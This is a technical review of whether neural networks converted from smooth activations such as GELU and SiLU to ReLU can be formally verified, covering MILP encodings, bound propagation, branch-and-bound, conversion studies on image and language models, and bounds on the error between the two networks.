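# Whether ReLU-converted networks can be verified completely in practice

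## How a ReLU-converted network is verified

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing can't establish this, because even the region around one small photograph contains more images than anyone could try. A verifier instead analyzes the network's formula, which consists of its weights, its sums, and its activation, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The exact verification tools were developed around one activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Many networks in use today, including most language models, have smoother activations. ReLU conversion replaces these with ReLU and then trains the network further to recover its accuracy. One reason to convert a network is to make it possible to use the exact tools on it.

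### Smooth activations and straight ones

ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother version, GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The sigmoid linear unit, SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), uses the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) instead of Φ (*Three Decades of Activations*, 2024). At x = 1, ReLU, GELU and SiLU give 1, 0.84 and 0.73; at x = −1, they give 0, −0.16 and −0.27.

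SiLU and ReLU are nearly equal far from zero, which is why conversion is feasible. *Stochastic activations* (2025) describes training with SiLU for most of the steps and ReLU for the last 5 to 20%. It attributes the smooth transition to the similarity of the two functions, which have the same value at 0 and behave alike for large positive and negative inputs.

The difference near zero matters a great deal for verification. Between its activations, a feed-forward network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so these steps are affine. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, and the whole network becomes a single affine function. There are only finitely many ways to fix the signs, so the network is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of finitely many regions with one affine function on each.

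GELU cannbe divided into affine pieces as ReLU can. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives its second derivative, φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the normal density. This is zero only at x = ±√2, so GELU is not straight on any interval, and a network built from it is generally curved throughout. The same is true of SiLU. Some verifiers branch on smooth activations, as in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), but they cannot finish by checking a finite set of affine pieces.

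### The query and its possible answers

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that must hold for every input in the region. The standard example is local robustness. The region is a box containing every image that can be made by changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most some small amount ε, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, express this as minimising, for each wrong class, the true class's score minus the wrong class's score over the box. The network is robust on the box if all these minima are positive. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, add the subtraction to the network as an extra layer with a single output, so the query is whether that output can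 fall below zero.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete input in the region that violates the property. An incomplete verifier can be sound and still return "unknown".

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. In practice every tool runs under a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches the limit also returns "unknown". Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give 300 seconds as the typical limit in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools. They also show that a longer limit can help little. On a classifier of handwritten digits with only 500 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, proved robustness for 33% of the images with a 10-second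 limit and 40% with a 2,000-second limit. Attacks had ruled out robustness for another 10%, so half the images were still undecided at the longer limit. A timeout shows only that the query was hard for that tool, not whether the property holds.

### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and the exact encoding

The difficulty of a query depends mostly on the number of ReLUs whose behaviour over the region is undetermined. Write x for the input of one neuron and y for its output. The verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on x that hold for every network input in the region. If l ≥ 0, then y = x throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0 throughout. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as an affine step. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable.

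Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region, so a larger ε tends to produce more unstable neurons in the same network. It also depends on how tight the computed bounds are. A neuron whose input never drops below 0.1 in the region still counts as unstable if a crude method computes a lower bound of l = −0.3. Stability differs from activation sparsity, which is the share of neurons that output zero on one given input. A neuron can output zero on the original photograph and still be active for another input in the box around it.

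An unstable ReLU has an exact description in mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a standard form for optimisation problems in which all constraints are linear and some variables may take only whole values. It needs one yes-or-no variable a and four constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − a),  with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 0 turns the third constraint into y ≤ 0. With y ≥ 0, this forces y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth constraint into y ≤ x. With y ≥ x, this forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0. So y always equals ReLU(x), and a records which side of the kink the neuron is on. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were among those who built a complete verifier on this encoding. The verifier combines the constraints for every neuron with the input box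 and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest possible output.

Stable neurons need no yes-or-no variable. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey the later work on this encoding, much of which concerns finding tighter bounds l and u. Tighter bounds show that more neurons are stable, and they also tighten the constraints on the neurons that remain unstable.

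To see why the constraints care about l and u, consider how a solver starts. It cannot try all the combinations of the a's at once, so it first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. For a given x, the third and fourth constraints then permit the largest y when u·a = x − l·(1 − a), that is, when a = (x − l)/(u − l). Substituting this back gives

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u]. Researchers had long known that the relaxed encoding is the same as this triangle, and Liao and colleagues write out a direct proof. A wider interval [l, u] makes the triangle bigger, so it includes more values of y that ReLU cannot output for a given x.

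### Bounding a small network

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the bounding methods at work:

y = 0.8 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5),  with x between −1 and 1.

Here y is the output of the whole network, and the property to prove is y > 0.2. A graph of y shows that the property holds. The output stays at 0.8 until x reaches 0, falls to 0.3 at x = 0.5 and stays there, which leaves a margin of 0.1. A network with thousands of inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier has to use bounds to prove the property.

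Interval bounds require the least computation. They are computed by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time, treating the neurons in each layer as if they varied independently. The first ReLU receives values in [−1, 1] and outputs values in [0, 1]. The second receives values in [−1.5, 0.5] and outputs values in [0, 0.5]. Both neurons are unstable. The smallest output compatible with these ranges is 0.8 − 1 + 0 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the property.

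The figure −0.2 would require the first ReLU to output 1 and the second to output 0 for the same input, but the first outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5. Liao and colleagues give a similar example in which two neurons reach their maxima only at opposite values of a shared input, so no input can reach the interval bound on their sum. These errors accumulate across layers. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and least precise of the common methods.

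Linear bound propagation, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The method bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is α times the neuron's input, where α can be any slope between 0 and 1. To find a lower bound on the output, the method works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if its coefficient is negative. This leaves an expression in terms of the previous layer's values, and the same step repeats until only the network's inputs remain.

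In the example the first ReLU has coefficient −1, so its upper line goes in, which is (x + 1)/2. The second has coefficient +1, so its lower line goes in, which is α(x − 0.5). The result is

y ≥ 0.8 − (x + 1)/2 + α(x − 0.5) = 0.3 − 0.5α + (α − 0.5)x.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum over [−1, 1] is at an endpoint. With α = 0 the minimum is −0.2, no better than the interval bound, and with α = 1 it is −0.7. With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.05 everywhere. No other slope gives a better bound, and the full triangle relaxation also gives 0.05. The true minimum is 0.3. The 0.25 gap comes entirely from the first neuron, because its upper line is 0.75 at x = 0.5, while ReLU(0.5) is 0.5.

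The choice of slope thus made the difference between −0.7 and 0.05 on a two-neuron network. DeepPoly, an early tool, uses a fixed rule to pick a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron. α-CROWN, a refinement, tunes all the slopes by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights.

The lines for a neuron require its l and u, and the tightest way to get these in this framework is to run the same backward procedure with that neuron treated as the output. A backward pass is fast enough to repeat on thousands of subproblems, and Li, Zhong and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

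### Branch-and-bound

The bound of 0.05 is sound, but it is not tight enough to show whether y stays above 0.2. Linear bound propagation alone is an incomplete method. Branch-and-bound makes it complete by splitting the problem wherever the bound is too loose.

1. Compute a lower bound on the output over the whole region. If it clears the threshold, the property holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which its input is at most 0. In each of them the neuron is affine and needs no relaxation.
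3. Recompute the bounds in both subproblems. Close those that clear the threshold and split the others again.
4. Stop when no subproblem is open. If all the unstable neurons in a subproblem have been through a split and its bound still falls short, what remains is an exact linear problem, and its solution supplies a counterexample.

Step 4 is where completeness comes from, and it rests on the network being piecewise linear.

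Splitting the first ReLU of the example at x = 0 gives two subproblems. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. The second receives values between −1.5 and −0.5, so it is now stable and also outputs 0, and the network's output is exactly 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU outputs x. The second receives values between −0.5 and 0.5 and stays unstable, but with slope α = 1 its lower line gives y ≥ 0.8 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.3. Both 0.8 and 0.3 exceed 0.2, which proves the property without splitting the second ReLU.

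If the property had been y > 0.4, the subproblem with x at least 0 would have stayed open. Splitting the second ReLU would then have left the piece with x between 0 and 0.5, where the network equals 0.8 − x. The network's minimum on this piece is 0.3, at x = 0.5, which is a counterexample.

Real tools search for counterexamples first. In the pipeline Li, Zhong and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN starts with a gradient-based attack, which quickly refutes many false properties. It then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and uses branch-and-bound only on the queries that neither step settles. For the controllers in their tutorial, which often have few inputs, the verifier splits the input box instead of the neurons. (In the example, the two kinds of split coincide because splitting the first ReLU cuts the input range at 0.) For splits on neurons, the β in the tool's name refers to the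 extension that adds the conditions "input at least 0" and "input at most 0" to the bound propagation. The graphics processor handles very large numbers of subproblems in parallel.

This combination has largely displaced the plain MILP encoding. Vidal and Ferry report that all the top tools in recent editions of VNN-COMP pair fast bound propagation with branch-and-bound. On the 500-ReLU digit classifier, Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP encoding with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. It proved 40% of the images robust, the same share as α,β-CROWN with a fifth of the time limit. Both methods are complete in theory, but with k unstable neurons either may have to check up to 2^k sign combinations. Tighter bounds let a tool skip more of them.

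### Which network the proof is about

A proof obtained in this way applies to the ReLU network, with its retrained weights, but not necessarily to the smooth original. Close average agreement on test data does not limit how far the two networks' outputs can differ at the worst point of a region. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) obtains such a limit by a different method. It replaces each activation with a piecewise affine function whose maximum error is known and includes these errors in the MILP, so the result applies to the original network. Conversion by training provides no such error bound, but none is needed when the converted network is deployed in place of the original, which is the case where conversion makes most sense.

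No published study found so far converts a trained smooth network to ReLU and then runs a complete verifier on the result. Some studies cover only part of this process. In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) train with the function x·Φ(λx), which is GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows, and swap in ReLU once λ is large. They name verification tools such as Reluplex and Marabou among their reasons for wanting ReLU networks, but their experiments measure accuracy after the swap and do not run a verifier.

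An older precedent is *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019), in which Shriver, Xu and colleagues removed layers from trained networks that were too large to verify, then trained the smaller networks to imitate the originals. One of the networks was DAVE-2, a steering network with more than 80,000 neurons. The verifier Neurify spent an average of over five and a half hours per property on the original and settled none of the ten properties. After five layers were removed, it proved all ten in about 40 minutes each. The complete verifier Reluplex could handle a much smaller version with only fully connected layers, and proved all ten properties in under a minute each. However, the mean squared error between that version and the original was 0.062, above the 0.01 given as the tolerable limit in the paper's own illustration.

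Results for DroNet, a drone controller, were poorer. Planet, another complete verifier, ran out of time or memory on 17 of 20 properties, even with most of DroNet's layers removed and its input cut to 10 by 10 pixels. Shriver and colleagues say that their procedure does not guarantee equivalence with the original network. Their original networks already used ReLU, so the gains came from shrinking the networks, and the study does not show how changing the activation affects verification time.

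The closest case for language models is *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026). Somani trained a model of GPT-2's size with LeakyReLU instead of GELU from the start, so no trained GELU model was converted. LeakyReLU is piecewise linear like ReLU, but keeps a small slope for negative inputs. A solver then checked one small circuit in the model, which chooses the right closing quotation mark, over 1,280 fixed prompts. Somani describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model". The proofs also apply to the circuit in exact arithmetic, whereas the model runs in rounded floating-point numbers.

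## Experiments that convert trained networks to ReLU

Several groups have replaced smooth activations with ReLU and measured the effect on accuracy. Their methods differ mainly in when the network adapts to the change. Pérez-Corral and colleagues shift the activation towards ReLU during training, so the final swap changes little. Most of the others swap the activation in a trained network, then train it further to recover accuracy.

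### Sharpening GELU before the swap

The λ-GELU function x·Φ(λx) multiplies its input by a gate Φ(λx) between 0 and 1. Raising λ makes the gate rise more steeply around zero. The function equals GELU(λx)/λ, so the curve for λ = 10 is the GELU curve shrunk tenfold in both directions. For example, GELU outputs −0.15 at x = −0.5. With λ = 10, the output is −0.015 at x = −0.05 and practically zero at x = −0.5.

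Each layer has its own λ, which all its neurons share. For the first 25% of the training epochs, the optimiser adjusts λ along with the weights. To keep λ above 1, Pérez-Corral and colleagues write it as 1 + log(1 + e^(s/t)) with t fixed at 0.1, and train s, which can be any real number. After the first 25% of epochs, they freeze s and increase every λ linearly, aiming for about 160 at the last epoch, while the weights continue to train. Finally, they take the checkpoint with the best validation score, replace every λ-GELU with ReLU and evaluate the network again without updating any weights.

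The target of 160 comes from comparing the gate with the abrupt step from 0 to 1 that ReLU uses. The area between the two is 2/(λ√(2π)), or about 0.8/λ. Requiring this area to be at most 0.005 gives λ ≈ 160. However, the best checkpoint can come before the end of the schedule, so λ may still be below 160 at the swap.

The study covers five classification tasks. The table gives validation accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. "Hardened" means trained with the rising λ, and the last column is for networks that used ReLU from the start.

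| Network and data | GELU | GELU after direct swap | Hardened, before swap | Hardened, after swap | ReLU from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network, Adult (census records) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 4-layer network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
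| DeiT-Tiny (vision transformer), TinyImageNet | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Swapping a trained network's activations directly for ReLU lowers accuracy by three to seven percentage points. If the network is hardened first, the swap itself lowers accuracy by at most two points. CIFAR-100 benefits most from hardening, with a final accuracy of 0.72 instead of 0.67. On Adult, hardening already lowers accuracy by four points, which is why the swap causes no further loss, and the final accuracy is only one point higher than after a direct swap.

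On four of the five tasks, a network trained with ReLU from the start does as well as the hardened one or better (last column), so the case for hardening is weaker than the comparison with a direct swap suggests. Hardening also takes up three quarters of the training run, so the experiment does not show how it would affect a network that was already fully trained. For small classifiers like these, a developer who wants a ReLU network and controls the training could use ReLU throughout.

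The method failed on the one language model in the study, GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 text collection. Replacing the activation caused a "severe deterioration" in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, both with plain GELU and after hardening, so Pérez-Corral and colleagues left GPT-2 out of their table of swap results. GPT-2 with ReLU throughout reached a perplexity of 30.5, against 28.5 with GELU, so the problem seems to be swapping without further training rather than ReLU itself. They suggest fine-tuning as a remedy and leave to future work whether the converted networks are useful to a verifier.

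### Fine-tuning after the swap

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, replaced GELU with ReLU in trained networks, then trained them for one more epoch. The accuracy of MaxViT-Tiny, an image classifier that combines convolutions with attention, went from 70.30% to 70.15%. A plain multilayer network went from 51.49% to 51.55%, and a ResNet from 94.03% to 93.05%.

Here conversion compares better with training on ReLU from the start, which gave 69.6%, 46.6% and 93.8% for the same three architectures. Starting with GELU gained the plain network about five points and MaxViT-Tiny half a point, but the ResNet lost most of a point. Smooth pretraining seems to help a lot in some cases where ReLU training goes badly, as it did in the plain network, which had no normalization layers. Otherwise it seems to make little difference.

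Shvetsov and colleagues say one epoch is enough because the networks already used their neurons much as ReLU networks do. Before conversion, 58% to 71% of activation inputs were negative. GELU maps these inputs to values between −0.17 and 0, while ReLU sets them to exactly 0. After conversion, 70% of activation outputs were zero in the plain network, 58% in the ResNet and 74% in MaxViT-Tiny.

The paper traces the surplus of negative inputs to the first steps of training. In a randomly initialised ReLU network, increasing an already positive activation input tends to increase the loss, which the paper proves for squared error and, approximately, for cross-entropy. Gradient descent therefore lowers the weights that feed into that input. These weights multiply mostly positive values, since ReLU outputs are never negative and GELU and SiLU outputs are positive on average, so lowering the weights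 pushes the input down, often below zero. For GELU and SiLU, the evidence is experimental. Batch normalization, which recentres each neuron's inputs, largely stops the drift.

Fine-tuning changed the share of negative inputs by only about seven percentage points in the plain network, four in MaxViT-Tiny and less than one in the ResNet. These are totals, so individual neurons could have changed more. But if most neurons changed little, the converted network's mix of stable and unstable neurons comes mostly from training with the smooth activation, and one epoch with ReLU does little to make the network easier to verify.

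### Conversions of language models

Work on language models started earlier and aimed instead to speed up text generation. When a neuron in a feed-forward layer outputs zero, the computer can skip the weights that would have multiplied that output. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) converted two 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon (originally GELU) and Llama (originally SiLU). They then trained each for another 30 billion tokens, roughly 3% of the text in Llama's original training.

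After conversion to ReLU, Falcon's average accuracy over nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%, and Llama's from 68.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy fell further on some tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, Falcon dropped from 74.5% to 69.2%. The share of zeros going into the second half of each feed-forward layer rose from about 1% to 94% in Falcon, but only to 62% in Llama. As in the image networks, the distribution of activation inputs barely changed during fine-tuning, so one can predict before conversion how many zeros ReLU will produce.

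Because of this difference between the two models, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried ReLU(x − 1) in Llama, which raised the share of zeros to about 95% with similar accuracy. A verifier could treat this function as an ordinary ReLU with the bias lowered by 1. In a second stage, they inserted extra ReLUs after the normalization layers, which lowered average accuracy a little further, to 64.8% for Falcon and 66.4% for Llama.

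Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, tried to get more zeros without the loss in accuracy. After swapping in ReLU and continuing training, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of each feed-forward layer's intermediate outputs, and increased its strength in stages. They compared the results with ReluLLaMA, an earlier conversion of LLaMA2 that used only the swap and further training. The scores in the table below come from different sets of tasks, so they can be compared only within a row.

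| Model | Conversion | Average score before | Average score after | Zeros after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Mirzadeh and colleagues, first stage | 66.8 | 65.2 | 94% |
| Llama 7B | Mirzadeh and colleagues, first stage | 68.4 | 67.1 | 62% |
| LLaMA2-7B | ReluLLaMA | 38.0 | 37.6 | 67% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Song and colleagues | 38.0 | 38.5 | 89% |
| LLaMA2-13B | ReluLLaMA | 44.1 | 42.7 | 72% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Song and colleagues | 44.1 | 44.9 | 89% |
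| MiniCPM-1B | Song and colleagues | 44.4 | 44.7 | 88% |

The small gains in the Song and colleagues rows may not come from ReLU, because the models' extra training included instruction data, which could raise the scores by itself. A converted model can also keep nearly the same average score and still behave quite differently from the original. ReluLLaMA-7B's overall score fell by only 0.3 points, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 13.0 to 5.8, and its reading comprehension score rose from 61.9 to 70.5.

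A third recipe prepares the model before the swap. *Stochastic activations* first tried switching from SiLU to ReLU for the last 5 to 10% of training. The loss spiked and then quickly recovered, but the resulting model, with 80% of its activations at zero, was "not competitive". Results improved when the earlier training chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the validation loss was 1.974 with SiLU throughout, 2.043 with ReLU throughout, and 1.992 with random mixing followed by a ReLU phase. Without the ReLU phase, the model trained with random mixing had a loss of 2.257 when run with ReLU. So even a model trained with some ReLU throughout needed a period with ReLU alone, which fits the failure of the unrepaired swap in GPT-2.

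*Turbo Sparse* (2024) changes the layer more heavily. Current models often use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply the outputs of two branches. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method puts a ReLU on both branches and continues pretraining, which recovers most of the original performance. However, the product of the two branches is not piecewise linear, even when both use ReLU.

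The case for pretraining language models with a smooth activation instead of ReLU is modest. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with several activations and found similar performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the same final loss for SiLU and ReLU at 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU. The 3-billion-parameter result in *Stochastic activations* is less favourable to ReLU. Conversion is therefore mainly of interest for existing models, because repeating their pretraining would take far more compute than fine-tuning.

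### Why many zeros do not mean many stable neurons

The conversion papers report accuracy and, in most cases, activation sparsity. They do not compute bounds on the neurons' inputs over a region, count unstable neurons or run a verifier. Sparsity describes one input at a time, and Song and colleagues report its average over a large sample of text, so a figure like 89% zeros does not mean that a verifier could ignore 89% of the neurons.

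Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), and let each input vary by up to 0.05 around the typical point (0.5, 1):

At the point, the input to the ReLU is 2(0.5) − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the neuron outputs 0. Over the box, the input has the range −0.1 ± 0.05·(2 + 1), or [−0.25, 0.05], so the neuron is unstable.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has input z at the centre of a box of radius ε, and the absolute values of its weights add up to N. Its input then ranges from z − εN to z + εN over the box. Sparsity at the centre depends only on whether z is negative, while stability depends on whether |z| is at least εN. A layer that is 90% zeros at the centre can therefore have no unstable neurons or only unstable ones, and a layer in which every neuron is active can also have no unstable neurons.

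Mirzadeh and colleagues studied how zeros change across inputs in OPT-6.7B, a language model that has used ReLU from the start. About 97% of its feed-forward neurons output zero on any one token, but about half were active at least once over the first 150 tokens of a text. Nearly half of the zeros on a given token therefore come from neurons that are active on at least one other token in the same passage. This is not an estimate of the number of unstable neurons, because different words are much further apart than the points of a small box.

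The penalty in *ProSparse* is also poorly suited to making neurons stable. It pushes down positive outputs, but has no further effect on a neuron for a given training input once the neuron outputs zero. An activation input of −0.01 therefore incurs no penalty, just like one of −1, although only the second leaves much room for perturbation. A conversion could reach 89% sparsity with many neurons just below zero, where small changes to the network's input would turn them on, though nobody appears to have checked whether this happens. Penalties designed for stability instead act on the bounds of a neuron's activation input over a region of network inputs.

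The last step of *ProSparse* replaces ReLU with a function that outputs zero below some positive threshold t and x above it. The output therefore jumps from 0 to t at the threshold, which the usual encoding of ReLU does not describe. Leaving out this step lowers LLaMA2-7B's results only slightly, from 89.3% to 88.1% zeros and from a score of 38.5 to 38.3.

Conversion may even remove some neurons that would have been easy to verify. In *Stochastic activations*, a model trained with ReLU from the start had 94.8% zeros, partly because many of its neurons had almost no incoming weight. These dead neurons contribute nothing to accuracy, but they are easy to verify because their inputs hardly vary over any region. They disappeared when training started with SiLU, which the paper gives as the reason for the better results. However, some of the extra working neurons could be unstable.

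The conversion studies do not report how many ReLUs have a sign that the bounds leave undetermined, and this count matters more than the size of the network. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes experiments with the MILP encoding in which computation time correlated strongly with this count and not with the total number of ReLUs. One pass of bound propagation would give the count for the smaller classifiers in the conversion studies. Shriver and colleagues had earlier reported accuracy and verifiability together. One of their reduced versions of DAVE-2 kept 74,045 of the original 82,669 neurons, had a squared error of 0.008 relative to the original, and took about 5,000 seconds per property to verify. No conversion study reports comparable figures for both error and verification time.

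### How far apart the two activations can be

If the smooth network stays in use and the ReLU version is used only for verification, a proof must account for the difference between the two. For λ-GELU, the difference at a single neuron has a simple upper bound.

For positive x, ReLU outputs x and λ-GELU outputs x·Φ(λx), so the gap is x·(1 − Φ(λx)), which equals x·Φ(−λx). For negative x, ReLU outputs 0 and the gap is −x·Φ(λx). Both cases fit one formula:

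ReLU(x) − x·Φ(λx) = |x|·Φ(−λ|x|).

The gap is never negative, so the smooth curve never rises above ReLU. Writing t = λ|x| turns the formula into (1/λ)·t·Φ(−t), where the part after 1/λ no longer depends on λ. Its derivative is Φ(−t) − t·φ(t), with φ the normal density as before. This is zero at t ≈ 0.75, where t·Φ(−t) ≈ 0.17. The largest gap is therefore

δ ≈ 0.17/λ, at x ≈ ±0.75/λ.

For ordinary GELU, δ is 0.17, and at λ = 160 it is about 0.001. SiLU is further from ReLU, with a largest gap of 0.28 at x ≈ ±1.28. The limit δ is more useful for a proof than the area that Pérez-Corral and colleagues used to choose λ. However large λ is, the gate differs from the step by nearly 1/2 for inputs very close to zero, and the activation stays close to ReLU there only because the gate multiplies an input that is almost zero.

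### Carrying the gap through the layers

A gap of 0.001 at each neuron can cause a larger one at the output, because the first layer's errors change the inputs to the second layer, which adds errors of its own. To bound the total, suppose a smooth network and a ReLU network have identical weights, as in the λ-GELU swap. Let eₖ be the largest difference between their outputs at any neuron in layer k, over the whole input region. Let Nₖ be the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in that layer.

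Consider one neuron, with input z̃ in the smooth network and z in the ReLU network, and write s for the smooth activation. Then

|s(z̃) − ReLU(z)| ≤ |s(z̃) − ReLU(z̃)| + |ReLU(z̃) − ReLU(z)| ≤ δ + |z̃ − z| ≤ δ + Nₖ·eₖ₋₁.

The first term on the right is the gap between the two activations at the same input. The second uses the fact that ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Both networks receive the same original input, so e₀ = 0, and the bound grows layer by layer:

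e₁ ≤ δ,  e₂ ≤ δ(1 + N₂),  e₃ ≤ δ(1 + N₃ + N₃N₂).

Multiplying the last of these by the sum of absolute weights into the output gives a bound E on the difference between the two networks' outputs. Proving that the ReLU network's output stays above E therefore proves that the smooth network's output stays above zero. A ReLU counterexample with an output below −E is also a counterexample for the smooth network. If the ReLU network's minimum output is between −E and E, it does not determine whether the smooth network's output stays above zero.

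For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = 0.8 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5), has one hidden layer and output weights of −1 and 1, so E = 2δ = 0.34/λ. Branch-and-bound proved that the ReLU network never falls below 0.3. With λ = 160, E is 0.002, so the smooth version stays above 0.297 and also satisfies y > 0.2. Any λ above 3.4 would be enough to prove this property. Ordinary GELU has λ = 1, so E is 0.34 and the lower bound is only −0.04. The GELU version does satisfy the property, since its true minimum on the region is 0.30, but this bound is too loose to prove it.

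The bound grows quickly with depth. Suppose the absolute weights into each neuron, including the output, add up to 5. With three hidden layers, E is 155δ, which is 0.16 at λ = 160 and 26 for ordinary GELU. With ten hidden layers, E is about 13,000 even at λ = 160. Real errors would be far smaller, since the errors from individual neurons would partly cancel and rarely all reach their maximum together. But a proof has to cover the worst case unless a tighter calculation rules it out.

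One such calculation uses each neuron's range of inputs. The gap |x|·Φ(−λ|x|) shrinks very quickly as x moves away from zero. At λ = 160, a neuron whose input stays at least 0.05 from zero contributes a gap of less than 10⁻¹⁶. The range must allow for error carried over from earlier layers, but nearly all new error comes from neurons whose inputs can approach zero, most of which are unstable. A conversion that left fewer unstable neurons would therefore make the ReLU network easier to verify and the proof easier to transfer.

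There are precedents for moving a proof between networks in this way. *DeepAbstract* (2020) simplifies a large network and bounds the resulting output error. It then uses DeepPoly's bounds on the simplified network to compute an interval containing the bounds DeepPoly would have found on the original, which can prove the original robust. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) compares the two networks' outputs over the whole region by subtracting an upper bound on the original's output from a lower bound on the simplified network's output. If the result is positive, the simplified network's output exceeds the original's by at least that amount everywhere in the region, and the verifier can adjust the property accordingly. Neither method was built for changes of activation, but a proof on a ReLU-converted network must also account for the error.

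Fine-tuning after the swap makes it much harder to transfer a proof to the original network, because the two networks no longer have the same weights. At every layer, this adds a term to the difference between their inputs to a neuron. The term can be as large as the sum of the absolute weight changes multiplied by the largest incoming activation. If 1,000 incoming weights each change by 0.001 and the activations reach 1, it can be as large as 1, which is a thousand times the activation gap at λ = 160. The recipes that worked on language models all include training after the swap. For those models, a proof about the converted network would in practice apply only to that network, so the converted network would have to be the one in use.

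## Worst-case cost and the neuron counts of converted networks

The conversion studies did not count unstable neurons, but a network's architecture limits how many it can have, and their number limits how much work a verifier may have to do.

### What NP-completeness does and does not mean

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer when given a suitable hint. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses the sign of every ReLU's input as the hint. Fixing the signs leaves a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. "Complete" means the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore give fast methods for many problems that have no known fast method.

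The hardness comes from the ability of ReLUs to encode logic. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact encoding of formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)", in which each bracket is a clause with three terms. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true, and four ReLUs for each clause. If p, q and r are the values of a clause's three terms, the clause adds this to the output:

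⅔·[ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(q − ½) + ReLU(r − ½)] − ReLU((p + q + r)/3 − ⅓).

When k of the three terms are true, the first part equals k/3. The subtracted part is (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A satisfied clause therefore adds 1/3 and an unsatisfied clause adds 0. Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs never give a higher output than the true-or-false inputs obtained by rounding them. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that can decide whether the output always stays below m/3 can also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

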